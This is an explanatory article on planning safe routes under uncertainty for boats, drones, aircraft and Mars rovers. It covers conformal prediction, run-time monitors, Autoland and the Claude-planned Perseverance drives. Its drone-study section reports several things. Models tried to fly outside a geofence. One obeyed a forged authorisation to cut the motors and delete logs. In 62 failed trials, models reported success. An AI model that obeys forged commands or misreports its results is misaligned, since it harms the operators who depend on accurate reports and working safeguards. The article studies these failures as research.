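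Some planners therefore define the set by Wasserstein distance, which is how far probability has to move, on average, to turn one distribution into another. This allows the outcomes themselves to move. In the storm example, suppose every member puts the cell 15 km from the route, so it would have to move 5 km to come within the dangerous 10 km. If the permitted average movement is 0.5 km, then in the worst distribution a tenth of the probability moves 5 km, and the risk is 10%. If the permitted average is 1 km, the risk is 20%.

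How far the estimated risk can be trusted depends on how much the actual error distribution is allowed to differ from the assumed one, and somebody has to choose that distance. In *U-OBCA*, a method for robots in narrow spaces, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) assume that the error distribution is within a known distance of a bell curve. They point out that this is always true if the distance is large enough, but a larger distance requires wider margins, which may leave no route through a narrow space. In *DRCC-LPVMPC*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) build their set of possible error distributions from measured differences between a vehicle's actual motion and its model's predictions. On a one-fifth-scale vehicle, their controller avoided obstacles that a version without this protection could not. However, measurements from a dry road might be a poor guide to the errors on ice, and allowing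 for different movements of known storms does not account for debris that is missing from the model.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a guarantee without requiring the forecast to be right. It looks at how wrong the planner has been in the past and subtracts a suitable margin from its next prediction. Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, apply it to the gap between a driverless car and other road users. For a boat avoiding storms, the steps would be:

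1. For each of n past voyages, record how much closer the storm came than the planner had predicted for the route it chose.
2. Sort these errors from smallest to largest.
3. For a failure rate of at most η, take error number k = (n + 1)(1 − η), rounded up.
4. Subtract that error from the predicted distance on the new voyage.

With 19 past voyages and a failure rate of 10%, k is 18. If the eighteenth error is 4 km and the planner predicts a distance of 15 km, the certified distance is 11 km, just outside the dangerous 10 km. The storm will stay at least as far away as the certified distance on at least 90% of voyages. A 1% failure rate needs at least 99 past voyages, and 0.1% needs 999. With fewer voyages, the method can't certify any distance.

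Because the errors come from routes the planner actually chose, the margin already accounts for the optimizer's curse. Chang and Ahmed tested this on 300 recorded driving sessions, and the certified gap held in 93.3% to 96.7% of the test cases, against a target of 90%. The planner had to subtract 1.43 metres when it used a single prediction of how others would move, but only 0.03 metres when it used the CVaR of several predictions. The guarantee holds either way, but better predictions make it more useful, since the planner could certify a gap of zero or more in 87.3% of cases instead of 68.7%.

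The 90% target is an average over all sessions. If a tenth of a fleet's voyages meet storms, the certified distance could hold on every calm voyage, fail on every stormy one, and still meet the target. An operator about to sail into bad weather would want a guarantee specific to bad weather, which requires enough past voyages in those conditions.

The method also assumes that the new voyage is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order doesn't affect the probabilities. Weather often breaks this assumption. Errors recorded in summer may be too small for winter, and a forecasting centre may change its model during the year. Voyages through the same storm also aren't separate evidence. Chang and Ahmed handle a similar problem by treating each driving session as one unit and taking its largest error. Similarly, a fleet that made 200 voyages through only 12 storms would have 12 units.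 The largest of those 12 errors can support a 90% guarantee, but 12 units are too few for 95%.

The planner must also stay the same. Chang and Ahmed require the predictions, the ranking, the fallback behaviour and anything else that affects the choice of route to be fixed before calibration. If a software update changes any of these, the operator has to collect the errors again, or at least rerun the new version on old voyages.

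### Margins by rule

The remaining option is to keep a set distance from each hazard and widen it when the forecast is poor. Balch and colleagues propose this for satellites. Operators would draw a region extending four standard deviations in every direction from each satellite's estimated position, and manoeuvre whenever two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. At most 0.227% of encounters should then end in a collision, assuming that the errors follow a bell curve and the estimates aren't biased.

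For the storm, the rule might be to stay at least 10 km plus two standard deviations of the forecast error away from the forecast position. The required distance is 20 km for a standard deviation of 5 km, 50 km for 20 km, and 210 km for 100 km. The route 15 km from the forecast position fails in all three cases, and under this rule a worse forecast makes it fail by more. If a storm was going to come within 10 km of the route, the route would pass this rule less than 5% of the time.

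That figure still depends on calibration. If the stated error is only two-thirds of the real one, as with the short-range temperature forecasts, the margin is really 1.33 standard deviations, and up to about 18% of dangerous storms could cross it. Wide margins also rule out a lot of safe water, as the old 1-2-3 rule for hurricanes did once forecasts improved. But an operator can check a margin by measuring the distance on a chart, without trusting the planner's risk calculation.

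## Can a language model plan a safe route?

In December 2025 the Mars rover Perseverance drove two routes that Claude, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic, had drawn from satellite images. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which operates the rover, checked and edited Claude's plans before sending them to Mars.

The planners described so far use a formula that defines a cost to minimise or a limit to obey. A language model takes instructions in ordinary words, such as "find a safe route", and nobody has written down how much extra distance it should accept to avoid a small chance of disaster.

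### Two drives on Mars

Perseverance needs a plan before it sets off because a radio signal from Earth takes about twenty minutes to reach it. For 28 years, human drivers have studied the terrain and laid out each rover's route as waypoints, usually no more than 100 metres apart, according to JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026). Perseverance steers around obstacles between waypoints, but it can't plan far ahead, so a badly placed waypoint can still lead it into dangerous terrain. In 2009 an earlier rover, Spirit, drove into a sand trap and never got out.

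For the two test drives, JPL gave Claude images from HiRISE, a camera orbiting Mars, and data on the ground's slope. The model identified bedrock, outcrops, boulder fields and sand ripples, and drew a continuous path with waypoints. Perseverance drove 210 metres on 8 December and 246 metres on 10 December.

Most of what is known about how the model worked comes from its developer. According to Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive*, the engineers first gave Claude data and experience from years of driving the rover. Claude then joined ten-metre segments into a path, criticised its own work and revised the waypoints. It wrote the commands in Rover Markup Language, which engineers had developed for an earlier Mars mission. Self-criticism can catch a waypoint on the wrong side of a boulder, but it uses the same images as the original plan, so it can't find a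 hazard that the images don't show.

JPL next ran the commands through a digital twin, a virtual copy of the rover, and checked more than 500,000 variables. JPL describes this as a way to make sure the commands were compatible with the rover's flight software. Anthropic describes it more broadly, as a check on the rover's projected positions and on hazards along the route. Either way, the simulation can't reveal sand that could trap the rover if that sand is missing from the virtual terrain, however many variables the engineers check.

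The engineers found the sand in pictures from the rover's own cameras. Claude had not seen these pictures, which gave a clearer view of sand ripples on both sides of a narrow corridor. The engineers divided the route more precisely at that point. Anthropic says that only minor changes were needed, but this one concerned the kind of hazard that ended Spirit's travels, and nobody knows whether the rover would have got through on the original waypoints.

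JPL's announcement overstates the model's independence. It says that Claude used the same imagery and data as human planners, which is inconsistent with the missing ground-level pictures. It also says that the model created the route without input from human route planners. But the map in NASA's *Mapping Perseverance’s Route With AI* shows that human drivers used the rover's pictures to choose the first short stretch of the 10 December drive. The map also shows "keep-in zones", the only areas where the rover's self-driving software may choose its own path. JPL's *Visualizing Perseverance’s AI-Planned Drive on Mars* shows that software weighing several possible paths from moment to moment, so Claude, the drivers and the rover all helped determine the path it took.

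An AI chose Perseverance's waypoints for the first time in December 2025. The rover has also had an autonomous mission planner on board since late 2023, which has raised its scientific productivity by more than 10%, according to Aerospace America's *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet* (2026). That software schedules the rover's activities to save time and energy (Chien, Francis and Gaines, *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, 2026).

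The drives show that a general-purpose model can turn orbital images into a draft route that experts will use after editing it. They are weak evidence about how often such a draft would be dangerous. Two successes in two attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 78%, at 95% confidence, by the arithmetic used earlier for forecasts. The drives also tested the whole process, including the edits, rather than the draft alone. A better test would have Claude and the human drivers separately plan the same fifty stretches, and have reviewers mark the dangerous waypoints without knowing who placed them.

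Anthropic reports that JPL's engineers expect the method to halve the time spent on route planning. The actual saving will depend on how long people spend comparing each draft with pictures the model hasn't seen. The version of Claude that JPL used is now at least a year old. A newer one may well draw better routes, but two drives are too few to establish an error rate for either version.

### Instructions in words and in formulas

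*Lost on Campus* (2026) tests how well models that take both images and text can navigate real surroundings. Its instructions make reaching the goal the most important objective, whereas Wongpiromsarn's rulebook for driverless cars put avoiding collisions first. The model must also take the most direct path possible and keep "a safe distance" from buildings. The instructions don't give that distance in metres, so the model has to judge how close is too close, and its judgement could change from one picture to the next.

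The same problem would arise with the boat's four plans, each of which was the safest under some risk measure. Two operators with the same priorities could easily word their requests differently. "Get the instruments there safely" might lead a language model to choose one of the three plans in which the boat sails, while "don't take any risks with the boat" might lead it to choose the plan in which the boat stays in port.

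A planner with a written objective can be just as wrong, but people can find out what it is doing. Ho, Adang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty*, describe a planner for a rover that has 24 hours to drill at three sites near the Moon's south pole, survey some ground and reach an exit point. It looks for the plan with the highest total of

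reward = R − α × Δt − β × τ²

where R is the credit for drilling, surveying or reaching the exit, Δt is travel time, and τ is the fraction of the 24 hours already used, capped at 1.5. The weights α and β are positive numbers that the designers chose.

The risk the planner deals with is running late. It treats craters and rocks as blocked squares on the map and has no term for getting stuck permanently. The rover finishes within the time limit in 99.5% of the planner's simulations, but that figure measures only punctuality. The planner also adds survey detours until they use up the time left over in a slow case, which it defines as the 90th percentile of travel time. This is equivalent to value at risk (VaR) with a 10% tail, and a cautious mission manager could ask for the 99th percentile instead.

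Ho and colleagues use a language model only to explain these plans and to rerun the planner when scientists ask "what if" questions. It can't override the planner. They class one of their test questions, "is it safe?", as ambiguous, and the correct response is to ask what the person means. When GPT-5.4 had access to the planner and its documents, 90.9% of the factual claims in its answers were supported, compared with 26.7% when it had neither. But it called all the tools an expert would have used, with the right settings, on fewer than half of the requests. Claude Opus 4.8 sometimes invented details, such as a figure of 1.4 hours that no tool had produced. Newer models from both companies were already out when the study appeared in November 2026.

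Rewording a question sometimes changed the answer. The assistant always gave the correct number of hours when asked about the "buffer", "slack" or "margin" before the deadline. But when asked in several ways how the planner weighs the amount of ice at a site against uncertainty about that amount, it sometimes gave the correct formula and sometimes claimed that uncertainty was only a tie-breaker. The rewording changed only the explanations, not the routes. Ho and colleagues could tell which explanation was wrong because they could compare it with the planner's formula. If the language model had chosen the route itself, they would have had nothing to check its explanation against.

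There is a little direct evidence that wording can also change what a model does. Ramos Silva and Burke (2026), in *An LLM-Agnostic, MAVLink-Based Drone Command and Control Interface and Agentic Harness*, had models fly simulated and real drones. For the real flights, they changed one paragraph of the standing instructions to say that the drone was real rather than simulated, that safety software limited every command, and that a human pilot could take over. Claude Haiku 4.5 then added a health check before take-off that it had left out in simulation. The change made the model more careful, but nobody had asked for the check in either version. An operator who reworded a paragraph for some other reason could lose such a check without noticing.

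One advantage of language models over a formula is that they may recognise a hazard nobody thought to list. For example, a model that can interpret a harbour photograph might notice the wreckage of a collapsed jetty. Much of the research from 2025 and 2026 tries to use this ability without letting the model make the final decision about safety.

### Checking what the model proposes

One approach is to let the language model suggest a plan and have other software test or complete it. *World-Model-Grounded LLM Planning for AUV and ASV Navigation Near Offshore Wind Farms* (Buchholz and Carlucho, 2026) describes such a system for an underwater robot and a small surface vessel. Language models can turn a mission into a list of actions, but they are poor at judging how long a thruster should run or whether the vehicle will drift into an obstacle. A second model, trained to predict the vehicle's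 motion, therefore works out the duration of each action, and the system replans as the vehicle moves.

For the surface vessel, a model that reads images also builds the obstacle map from satellite pictures, nautical charts and forecasts. It identifies which areas are navigable with 96% accuracy. The remaining 4% can include open water marked as blocked, which makes the trip longer, or a turbine foundation marked as open water, which could cause a collision. A motion model can't correct the second error because it tests the route against the same faulty map.

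*PEACE* (2026) applies the idea to drones. The language model writes the whole mission as one list of structured commands, and ordinary software carries it out. A separate layer enforces limits such as a maximum altitude or a geofence, the boundary of the area where the drone may fly. People can inspect the complete list before the flight, which they can't do when a model generates each command during the flight. But the safety layer enforces only the limits it has been given, so a drone can stay below the maximum altitude and inside the geofence and still fly into a thunderstorm.

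Rover researchers have given the model narrower jobs. *OWLS* (2026) uses a verbal description of the terrain to produce a map of suitable speeds for a conventional planner. In *VLM-Empowered Multi-Mode System for Efficient and Safe Planetary Navigation* (Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), a model rates the difficulty of the ground from pictures, and the rover switches to a navigation mode designed for that terrain. The paper reports a 79.5% gain in efficiency over a rover that always uses the cautious mode, with no loss in obstacle avoidance. Conventional software still steers the rover, but the language model's output determines how cautiously it drives. If the model misclassifies soft sand as easy ground, the rover crosses it in the wrong mode.

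### Translating instructions into constraints

A language model can also translate an instruction into mathematics and leave the planning to a conventional solver. Ping, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enabled Low-Altitude UAV Natural Language Navigation via Signal Temporal Logic Specification Translation*, do this for drones. Signal temporal logic is a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. It uses G for "always" and F for "at some point". The instruction to avoid an obstacle at all times and reach the goal within 20 seconds becomes

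G[0, T] (not in obstacle) and F[0, 20] (in goal)

where T is the end of the mission. The solver looks for a flight path that meets both conditions and that the drone can physically fly. It prefers paths that meet the conditions by a wide margin and need little control effort.

In this example no such path existed, because the obstacle was directly in the way and the drone's top speed was 5 metres per second. The solver identified the conflicting conditions, and the language model chose to relax the time rather than the place. The solver then extended the deadline to 30 seconds. The language model never sets the size of a change, and the system never gives it the option of relaxing obstacles or no-fly zones.

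This assumes that the designers know in advance which conditions matter for safety. For a drone carrying a defibrillator, a ten-second delay could matter more than flying closer to a tree. An operator would need to know that the deadline had moved.

Ping and colleagues used a very small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-0.5B. Without extra training, it translated 45.2% of instructions correctly. After training on 20,000 examples with worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, it reached 98.0% on about 4,000 new instructions, a higher score than that of an older model 26 times its size. In one real mission, their drone searched three areas within 60 seconds and stayed out of five no-fly zones.

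An accuracy of 98% still leaves about 80 wrong translations in 4,000, and the solver can't detect all of them. The solver reports a conflict if a translation makes the task impossible, but if the translation leaves out one of the five no-fly zones, the solver returns a route that provably satisfies the wrong formula. A person can catch this omission more easily than a bad judgement inside a language model, by counting the three search areas and five no-fly zones that the formula for the search mission should contain.

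The formulas also treat the position of every obstacle as known. The margin is a distance, and the solver doesn't calculate the chance that a moving storm will cross the route. Someone who wanted a 1% risk limit would first have to turn the forecast into a zone of the right size, using methods like those in the earlier sections.

### Letting the model give the commands

The third approach is to let the model fly the vehicle, one command at a time. Ramos Silva and Burke let models choose from 98 commands and queries, such as taking off, flying to a coordinate or reading the battery level. After each one, the model received the result and chose the next. A server between the model and the drone checked every command against a geofence, and the researchers judged success from flight data rather than the model's own report.

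The main test used eleven model configurations, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5, on simulated drones with two common autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4. The flights took place in August 2026, when some of the models, such as Claude Haiku 4.5, were already most of a year old. Newer models have come out since.

| Task | Result |
|---|---|
| Five short flights and a settings change, ArduPilot | 76% to 100% success, depending on the model |
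| The same tasks, PX4 | 60% to 100% |
| Find the nearest hospital, fly there and return | 37 of 51 trials |
| Supervise a survey lasting over ten minutes | 3 of 9 trials |
| Order to fly 50 km away, far outside the geofence | no drone left the permitted zone in 110 trials |
| Real drones, nearly all in a netted cage with a safety pilot | 25 of 27 trials |

The success rates may be slightly too high because the researchers loosened several rules after some of the flights, though they estimate that the most important change lowered the overall failure rate by only 0.3 percentage points. A larger limitation is that none of the ten missions involved bad weather or a choice between routes with different risks. The results therefore show how well models carry out a flight somebody has described, but they are little evidence of whether the models would choose a safe one.

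The geofence held only because the server enforced it. In 48 of the 110 trials the model declined the order to leave the permitted area, but in the other 62 it tried to comply, and the server blocked every attempt. All 62 attempts had the same distant target, so they are a narrow test of the fence. They are better evidence about the models, which tried to leave the permitted area in more than half the trials. Poor knowledge of the rules may be part of the problem. In *UAVBench* (2025), Qwen3 235B scored 76% and GPT-5 Chat 65.5% on questions about drone policy and compliance, although both scored above 96% on security.

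A geofence can't prevent every dangerous command. In another test, the model received a message with a forged authorisation code and orders to cut the motors, climb to 5,000 metres and delete the flight logs. Grok 4.20 with its reasoning switched off cut the motors in all ten of its main trials. With reasoning switched on, the same model refused every time. Cutting the motors doesn't take a drone outside its permitted area, so the command didn't trigger the fence. The server required confirmation for dangerous commands, but a model that had accepted the forged order could confirm the command itself.

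The models were also unreliable at timing, which matters for any mission plan that depends on waiting for weather to pass. When asked to hover for about ten seconds, they came within two seconds of the target in only 26 of 110 simulated flights, and the longest hover lasted 26.7 seconds. The models had no clock, so they could wait only by repeatedly requesting readings. All 110 flights counted as successes because the scoring checked altitude and landing but not duration.

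Across all the tests, 123 of 1,037 scored trials failed, and in 62 of those the model reported success to the operator. Nearly half of these false reports repeated an incorrect success message from the server. In the clearest case where the server wasn't solely at fault, a model reported the mission complete and in the same message gave the drone's position as 1,209 metres from where it should have landed. The most common failure also involved the server's success messages. After a movement command, "success" meant that the drone had accepted the command, but models gave the next one before the drone had arrived.

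The long survey went much better when the model wasn't supervising it. With the flight plan stored on the server and a simple script to start it, a simulated drone flew for 37.8 minutes and completed every item, even though the script was disconnected for four minutes. This result supports having a language model write the whole plan before departure, as Claude did for Perseverance, and letting conventional software carry it out.

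## What should a planner do when nobody can confirm its choice?

The simulated survey drone had its whole plan stored in advance, so it kept flying and needed no new instructions during the four minutes its control script was disconnected. A vehicle that encounters something its plan doesn't cover may need instructions when nobody can give them.

A planner may be unable to get its choice confirmed because people are too far away, as with a rover on Mars, because a storm, a broken antenna or a hill has cut the link, or because the person on board is unconscious. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an F-16 student pilot who passed out in a tight turn in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An instructor in another aircraft saw the dive and radioed three times for the student to recover,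 but could do nothing else.

There may also be too little time for a person to confirm the choice. *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* (2026) gives its emergency planner three seconds to find a route after an engine failure, because a Cessna 182 takes roughly that long to settle into a steady pitch. Nobody could read a map and approve a route in three seconds. Or one person may be responsible for too many vehicles. If an operator supervises 20 boats and each decision takes two minutes, the last boat waits 40 minutes when a storm forces a decision for every boat at once.

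### Decisions made before departure

An operator who will be out of reach during a trip can approve rules for it in advance. For example, a boat might have permission to continue while the chance of a gale ahead stays below 5%, and orders to head for shelter if it rises above that. The planner then only has to work out which rule applies.

A lost-link procedure is a set of such conditions for a single event. For the boat, it might be:

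1. Keep to the approved route for ten minutes, since many breaks are short.
2. Then hold position, if the water is calm and clear of shipping, and try the backup radio.
3. After an hour, go to the nearest approved shelter that the battery can reach with its reserve intact.
4. If the link comes back, report and wait for confirmation before resuming the mission.

Many small drones have a short procedure: climb to a preset height, fly straight back to the take-off point and land. This works well over open fields, but it can go wrong if a crane on the route is taller than the preset height, the take-off point was the deck of a ship that has since moved, or the wind is too strong for the battery to get the drone home.

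The planner can also prepare emergency routes in advance. The search in *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning* took about 2.9 seconds on average to find a route that avoided busy airspace. This is so close to the three-second limit that a fair number of searches probably overran it. The paper therefore recommends calculating emergency routes before the flight, for many points along the flight plan, so the aircraft only has to look one up. A person could check these routes before takeoff, although the weather may have changed by the time the aircraft needs one.

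The last decision before departure is whether to go at all. Waiting in harbour is usually safe and has few drawbacks, so a planner that won't be able to ask for help later can apply strict tests there. It might refuse to start without a working backup radio, a recent forecast and two shelters within reach. The same tests would make no sense halfway across, where a boat with a broken backup radio still has to go somewhere. Refusing to start is also a poor default when delay does harm, as with the defibrillator drones that bad weather kept on the ground.

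### Keeping a fallback within reach

Approved fallback states are useful only if the vehicle can still reach one. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles per hour, two feet from a wall. The car hasn't hit anything, so it is still within the rules, but it can't stop in time. They therefore separate the states the rules allow from the smaller set in which the vehicle can keep obeying the rules with the brakes and steering it has. A planner has to keep the vehicle inside the smaller set.

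*Multi-Agent gatekeeper* (2025), on flight planning for urban aircraft, includes a backup path in every plan. Each candidate plan consists of a preferred route, a switch time, and a backup path that starts at the switch time. The backup path must lead to a set of states where a simple controller can keep the aircraft safe from then on. The aircraft follows the preferred route until the switch time and then takes the backup path, unless the planner has found another acceptable plan by then. The aircraft therefore has a path to follow even if the planner crashes or fails to find a new plan.

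A fallback keeps an aircraft safe only as long as its fuel lasts. A holding pattern works for an hour or so, and an airport works only while the aircraft has enough fuel to reach it. The point of no return is the place beyond which the aircraft can no longer get back.

Suppose a drone flies at 60 km/h in still air and has 60 minutes of battery, of which the operator keeps 10 in reserve. On the way out, a 10 km/h tailwind gives it a ground speed of 70 km/h. The distance out must equal the distance back, so with U minutes of usable battery the latest time to turn round is

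t = U × (speed back) / (speed out + speed back)

If the headwind on the way back is 10 km/h, as forecast, the drone returns at 50 km/h. It must turn back within 50 × 50 / (70 + 50) = 20.8 minutes, when it is 24.3 km out. But the forecast is uncertain. If the forecast error follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 6 km/h, the headwind has a 5% chance of exceeding about 20 km/h and a 1% chance of exceeding about 24 km/h.

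| Headwind the plan allows for | Latest turn | Distance out | Chance of using the reserve | Chance of running flat before home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 km/h (the forecast) | 20.8 min | 24.3 km | 50% | 1.7% |
| 20 km/h | 18.2 min | 21.2 km | 5% | 0.06% |
| 24 km/h | 17.0 min | 19.8 km | 1% | 0.01% |

Turning back about 3 km earlier cuts the chance of losing the drone by a factor of nearly 30, but turning back another 1.4 km earlier helps much less.

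The drone should also recalculate its turning point as it flies. Suppose it measures a tailwind of 16 km/h on the way out, and the forecast for the way back is now a headwind of 16 km/h, with a standard deviation of 3 km/h. To keep the chance of using the reserve at 5%, the drone has to turn after 17.0 minutes. If it relied on a timer set before take-off to 18.2 minutes, it would fly 1.5 km too far. This error is easy to miss because the tailwind puts the drone ahead of schedule when it needs to turn back.

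Passing the point of no return isn't always a mistake, because the drone may be able to land at its destination or in a field along the way. The planner can do the same calculation for each landing place and give one up only when the drone is likely enough to reach another.

### A simple monitor over a complex planner

When no person can check the planner, other software can do part of the job. Run-time assurance puts a small monitor between the planner and the vehicle:

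1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the action would lead, and whether the vehicle could still stay safe afterwards.
3. If it could, the action goes ahead unchanged.
4. If not, a backup controller replaces or adjusts the action.

Engineers then have to verify the monitor and the backup but not the planner, which may be far too complicated to verify. They can also update the planner without repeating that verification. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) stresses that the backup doesn't have to match the planner's abilities. Designers deliberately give up performance in the backup so that people can analyse it. A boat's backup controller might only be able to turn the bow into the waves and hold it there. Hobbs and colleagues add that a monitor increases confidence in a system but doesn't make up for a planner that nobody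 has any reason to trust.

The F-16 in the 2016 incident had a monitor of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), with a human pilot in place of the planner. According to the US Air Force's Air Combat Command, Auto GCAS compares the jet's predicted path with a stored terrain map and warns the pilot of a likely crash. If the pilot does nothing, it rolls the jet upright and climbs at five times the force of gravity. It recovered the student's jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The manufacturer's page, Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, credits the system with saving 12 aircraft and 13 pilots.

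A monitor can also make smaller corrections. *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026) reports F-16 flight tests in which software enforced limits on acceleration, altitude and position. The software blended safe commands into the pilot's own, and only as much as necessary.

All these monitors check whether the vehicle will crash or leave its limits, and a vehicle can ruin its mission without doing either. Tsai and Hariri (2026), in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, gave a simulated car a faulty planner that skipped required checkpoints, entered restricted areas or wasted its fuel budget. They ran each monitor 108 times:

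| Monitor | Missions completed | Mission faults detected | Interventions per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 0% | 0 |
| Driving safety only | 44% | 0% | 1.4 |
| Mission rules, checked now | 44% | 41% | 30.3 |
| Driving safety and mission rules, predicted ahead | 73% | 59% | 5.4 |

The third monitor detected many faults and intervened constantly, but the car completed no more missions than it did with no monitor. Once the car had broken a rule, it was often too late to recover. The fourth monitor, which Tsai and Hariri propose, predicts whether the car can still finish on its remaining budget, much as the drone calculates when to turn back. More than a quarter of missions with this monitor still failed, so it is far from able to replace a competent planner.

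A monitor also depends on its own model of the world. For example, Auto GCAS can't avoid a hill that is missing from its terrain map.

### Autoland: an aircraft that must land somewhere

Garmin Autoland can land a small aircraft when the pilot can't. It starts when someone on board presses a button or the pilot stops responding. According to AVweb, an aviation news site, it then compares airports by runway length, distance, terrain, weather and remaining fuel, flies to the one it selects, lands, stops and shuts down the engine.

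A planner should make the choice with a weighted ranking. Twin & Turbine's *Garmin Autoland* reports that the software gives each factor a weight and ranks the airports in 0.8 seconds or less, and that test pilots judged whether its choices were sensible. (Plane & Pilot's *Teaching Garmin Autoland To Think Like A Pilot* puts the time at 0.3 seconds.) A weighted total may not show which factor decided the choice, but a passenger whose pilot is unconscious does not need an explanation, and the weights were reviewed on the ground years earlier.

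A planner must still choose when nobody can confirm its choice. A patent application for an autoland device, copied on uspto.report, describes a device that gives each destination a positive score if it is optimal and a negative score if it isn't. If no destination has a positive score, the device selects one with a negative score. A risk limit wouldn't help here, because rejecting every airport would leave the aircraft in the air until it ran out of fuel.

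The system also lacks much information. FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, a notice from the US aviation regulator about the first three models to have the system, warns other pilots that the system doesn't check for closed runways, follow air traffic control's instructions, or detect other traffic or people and equipment on the runway. Twin & Turbine (2019) reported that the system uses weather data sent to the aircraft but not the aircraft's own radar. If it loses the GPS signal, it flies straight on and doesn't try to land until the signal returns.

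Autoland doesn't need anyone to confirm its plan, but it partly makes up for this by broadcasting what it will do. It makes a mayday call, waits 25 seconds so that controllers can move other aircraft, and then announces its airport, runway and landing time. The plan is safe only if people on the ground hear it and clear the way.

The first real emergency for Garmin's Autoland came on 20 December 2025. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) reports that a Beechcraft King Air carrying only two pilots lost cabin pressure at 23,000 feet after leaving Aspen, Colorado. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the system engaged automatically. It chose Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver and announced "pilot incapacitation" on the radio, although both pilots were conscious. Controllers held other aircraft back, and the King Air landed safely.

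The operating company said the pilots had deliberately left the system on. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains, and they didn't know why the pressure had failed. The company also said the system was all-or-nothing, so the pilots couldn't, for instance, keep its route and landing but take back the radio to correct the false announcement. They watched the system and were ready to take over, so they could veto its plan, but it had no way to record their approval. Ryan reported in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the FAA was investigating.

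The false announcement seems to have done little harm, because the aircraft needed a clear runway anyway. But the software had treated a lack of response as a sign that the crew was unconscious, and controllers had to work with that guess. A button for "crew conscious, leaving Autoland on" would have let the crew give them better information.

By October 2026, more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had Autoland (Walsh, 2026, *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft*). The landing near Denver was still its only recorded activation in a real emergency (Daleo, 2026, *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*). One success in one attempt is compatible with a failure rate of up to 95%, at 95% confidence, so nearly all the evidence that Autoland works comes from testing. Garmin had made 800 test flights in one model by spring 2019.

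How much evidence an automatic landing system needs depends on who is on board. Passengers who can't fly would very probably die without it, so a system that landed safely nine times in ten would be a huge improvement for them. The same system would be terrible for two conscious pilots, who could land the aircraft themselves.

### Perseverance: a rover that can wait

When Perseverance's navigation software finds no safe way forward, the rover stops and engineers look at the problem the next day. In *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission*, Verma, Maimone and colleagues (2025) class most of these stops as normal, since the rover has avoided an obstacle nobody knew about.

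Perseverance's driving software looks up to 15 metres ahead, according to JPL's *NASA's Perseverance Mars Rover Ready to Roll for Miles in Years Ahead*. *MLNav* (2022) describes how the software plans each short stretch of driving. It builds a height map from pairs of camera images and ranks the candidate paths by how much progress they make towards the goal. It then checks them for collisions in that order until it reaches a cut-off, and takes the best path it has checked. These checks take up most of the computing time, so a better path further down the list may never be checked. The rover may therefore take a less efficient route, but it still takes only paths that have been checked.

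*Fast Approximate Clearance Evaluation for Rovers with Articulated Suspension Systems* (Otsu, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) explains the check. Calculating exactly how six wheels will settle on rough ground is too slow for the rover's computer, so the software finds the highest and lowest ground that each wheel could touch and works out the worst position these heights could put the rover in. It rejects the path if that position could tilt the rover too far, strain its suspension or bring its belly too close to the ground. It also rejects paths where a wheel could drop more than 35 centimetres, the limit NASA gives.

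Otsu and colleagues use a worst-case rule with no probabilities. They accept false alarms but not missed hazards, because nobody can go to Mars to repair a rover. When a test rover drove 130 metres on Earth, its actual position stayed within the calculated limits 98.74% of the time. Small errors in the camera's height measurements caused the exceptions. Allowing for an extra 15 millimetres of height error raised the figure to 100%, but that figure comes from the same drives that revealed the problem.

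Too much caution can also stop a mission. The software on earlier rovers treated the whole vehicle as a disc that must not overlap any obstacle, and it frequently found no path where rocks covered 10% of the ground. In parts of Jezero Crater, rocks cover 15% to 20%. The newer check lets Perseverance straddle a rock that fits beneath it. But Verma and colleagues report that in 2024 the rover entered terrain where it could find no workable path under its conservative settings, and people had to guide it for two months.

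Perseverance's overall record is very good. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the rover had driven 42.3 km by December 2025, more than 90% of it autonomously, including a record 411.7 metres in one Martian day. But "autonomously" covers several driving modes, and the software was free to find its own way round hazards for about 75% of the distance.

A clearance check based on shape can't detect every hazard. Mostly buried rocks jammed the rover's steering. One slope of 15 to 20 degrees looked easy even to the human planners, but its surface was so loose that the wheels slipped and many drives stopped early. A separate monitor stopped those drives. It measures the rover's movement by comparing successive pictures of the ground, and halts the rover if it slips too much.

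That monitor failed on a stretch of ground so featureless that the software had nothing to compare. Within 75 metres, 34 measurements failed, which ended two drives. For the third drive, the engineers switched off the rule that stops the rover after such failures and instead required one good measurement every 20 metres. They knew the rover could free itself even after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward, and the ground there was firm. The measurements kept failing for 26 metres and then recovered. The rule could be strict because stopping delayed the rover by only a few days, which gave people time to decide when it was too strict.

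### Landers: a choice that can't wait

A lander has the same signal delay as a rover but can't stop and wait for instructions. When Perseverance arrived on 18 February 2021, its software had to choose a touchdown point during the descent. The software located the lander by matching photos of the ground to a map made from orbit. A second stored map graded the terrain for hazards such as rocks and steep slopes. The software worked out which part of this terrain the lander could still reach and picked the safest point there, and Perseverance landed safely.

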